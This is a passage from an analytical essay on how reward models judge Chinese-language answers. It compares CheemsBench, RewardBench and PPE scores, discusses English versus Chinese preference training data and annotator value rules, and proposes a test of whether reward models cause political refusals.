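For each prompt, annotators compared the answers in five overlapping groups of three. Their judgements could conflict, for example if one annotator preferred A to B, another B to C and a third C to A. The researchers treated the answers in such a loop as equally good and ranked the rest around them. About a fifth of the human judgements conflicted, compared with 26% to 32% when GPT-4o did the labelling.

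The table shows how often each model ordered two answers as the annotators did, next to its RewardBench score:

| Model | RewardBench | Public Chinese prompts | Chinese user instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma 2 27B | 93.8 | 75.4 | 74.8 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 93.1 | 72.1 | 70.1 |
| InternLM2 20B | 90.2 | 71.4 | 65.2 |
| InternLM2 7B | 87.6 | 71.2 | 64.4 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 82.2 | 64.2 | 61.9 |
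| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as a judge | – | 73.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as a judge | – | 71.3 | 63.7 |
| CheemsRM | 91.9 | 85.7 | 83.2 |

The Qwen models here are chat models prompted to judge, so the table does not show how well Qwen's own reward model handles Chinese. Skywork's 27B model did best among the three developers' models, although Wen and colleagues describe its training data as English. InternLM2's reward models were trained on both English and Chinese but did worse, especially on the instructions from real users.

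Skywork's 27B model is about 19 points less accurate on CheemsBench than on RewardBench, and InternLM2's 20B model is 19 to 25 points less accurate. Wen and colleagues see this as evidence that reward models need to improve in Chinese. But the tests differ in more than language, since RewardBench often contrasts a good answer with one that has a definite flaw, while CheemsBench involves ranking ordinary answers. PPE's human preferences are more like CheemsBench in this respect and mostly not in Chinese, yet InternLM2's 20B model scores only 61.0 on them, lower than on either part of CheemsBench.

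PPE would allow a fairer comparison, because its 1,823 Chinese and 8,842 English pairs come from the same website and voting procedure. Someone could score the same reward models separately on each language. The Chinese sample is large enough to detect a difference of about three points, though Chinese and English users may ask different kinds of questions, which could explain part of any difference.

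### English preferences and Chinese answers

Wen and colleagues also trained reward models on different preference datasets, all starting from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and tested them on CheemsBench:

| Training data | Language | Public prompts | User instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | English | 76.8 | 74.8 |
| Skywork | English | 75.7 | 74.9 |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | English | 75.3 | 74.0 |
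| HH-RLHF-cn | Chinese | 70.4 | 64.6 |
| Huozi | Chinese | 72.8 | 68.2 |
| Zhihu | Chinese | 46.3 | 48.7 |
| Cheems, labelled by GPT-4o | Chinese | 77.8 | 74.3 |
| Cheems, labelled by people | Chinese | 85.2 | 82.3 |

The best existing English datasets beat the best existing Chinese one. The base model already knew Chinese, so it could apply preferences learned in English to Chinese answers. HH-RLHF-cn, which appears to be a Chinese version of Anthropic's data, did five to nine points worse than the English original. Poor translation may be the reason, but the researchers did not test this.

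A reward model trained on data from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, did slightly worse than chance. Training on data from StackExchange's mathematics board gave scores of 74.9 and 71.9. The Qwen researchers had similarly found that the choice of forum mattered greatly when they trained on votes.

In the Cheems project, training on about 38,000 human-labelled comparisons worked better than training on 332,000 labelled by GPT-4o. Filtering GPT-4o's labels with a reward model trained on the human ones closed most of the gap, which resembles Skywork's experience with human guidance. However, the project's training data and its benchmark, CheemsBench, followed the same annotation procedure. The project's reward model, CheemsRM, may therefore have learned this team's standards, much as fine-tuning improved the first Qwen reward model mainly on Qwen's own tests. Its lead on CheemsBench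 does not prove that it predicts Chinese users' preferences that much better than the other models.

Better evidence comes from people's ratings of answers that reward models chose. Wen and colleagues had 26 reward models choose the best of 32 answers to each of 87 new Chinese instructions, and annotators compared the chosen answers with a fixed baseline. CheemsBench scores tracked the resulting win rates more closely than scores on RewardBench, RMB or a version of CheemsBench labelled by GPT-4o. As in the first of Malik and colleagues' experiments, nobody trained a policy, so CheemsBench's advantage may not extend to reinforcement learning.

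### Which values do the labels carry?

Tests that compare a reward model with human labels also measure its agreement with the rules the annotators followed. The Cheems project's published rules on harmlessness require annotators to reject discrimination, violence and privacy violations, and to uphold "core socialist values", the Chinese Communist Party's official list of national and civic values. Some of the public prompts come from Flames, a test of Chinese models' values, so the rule on socialist values may have affected some rankings.

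The published safety criteria for GPT-4o's labels do not mention these values. Part of the difference between the human and GPT-4o labels may therefore come from different instructions rather than from humans understanding Chinese better. Wen and colleagues do not report how often the rule decided a comparison.

Cheems is not a project of any of the four developers, so its rules are not evidence about theirs. For Qwen2.5, Alibaba published only a short description of each labelling criterion. The bias criterion requires answers to treat all topics fairly and follow "widely accepted moral and ethical standards", but the description doesn't name the standards or give examples. Annotators would need more than this to decide whether an answer about a disputed territory or a banned book is acceptable. The principles for Qwen2's safety data are also known only from a brief mention. DeepSeek published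 the number of prompts used to train R1's safety model, but this does not show how it distinguished safe answers from unsafe ones.

Anyone can measure how often a released model refuses political questions, but the refusal rate doesn't identify the cause. A model may refuse because its pretraining data left out the subject, because its fine-tuning examples included refusals, or because a reward model scored refusals highly. In a company's own chat service, a separate filter may also block the answer. The developers' published accounts do not trace political refusals to a reward model.

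InternLM2 offers the best chance of separating these causes, because Shanghai AI Laboratory released its reward models and its chat models from before and after reinforcement learning. A researcher could ask both chat models about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and, for comparison, the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. The reward model would be a likely cause if refusals increased after reinforcement learning only for Tiananmen, and if the reward model scored a refusal above an accurate answer only for Tiananmen. Researchers can also run the reward-model comparison on Skywork's reward models. To run the full test on Qwen's and DeepSeek's chat models, outsiders would need the reward models used to train them.
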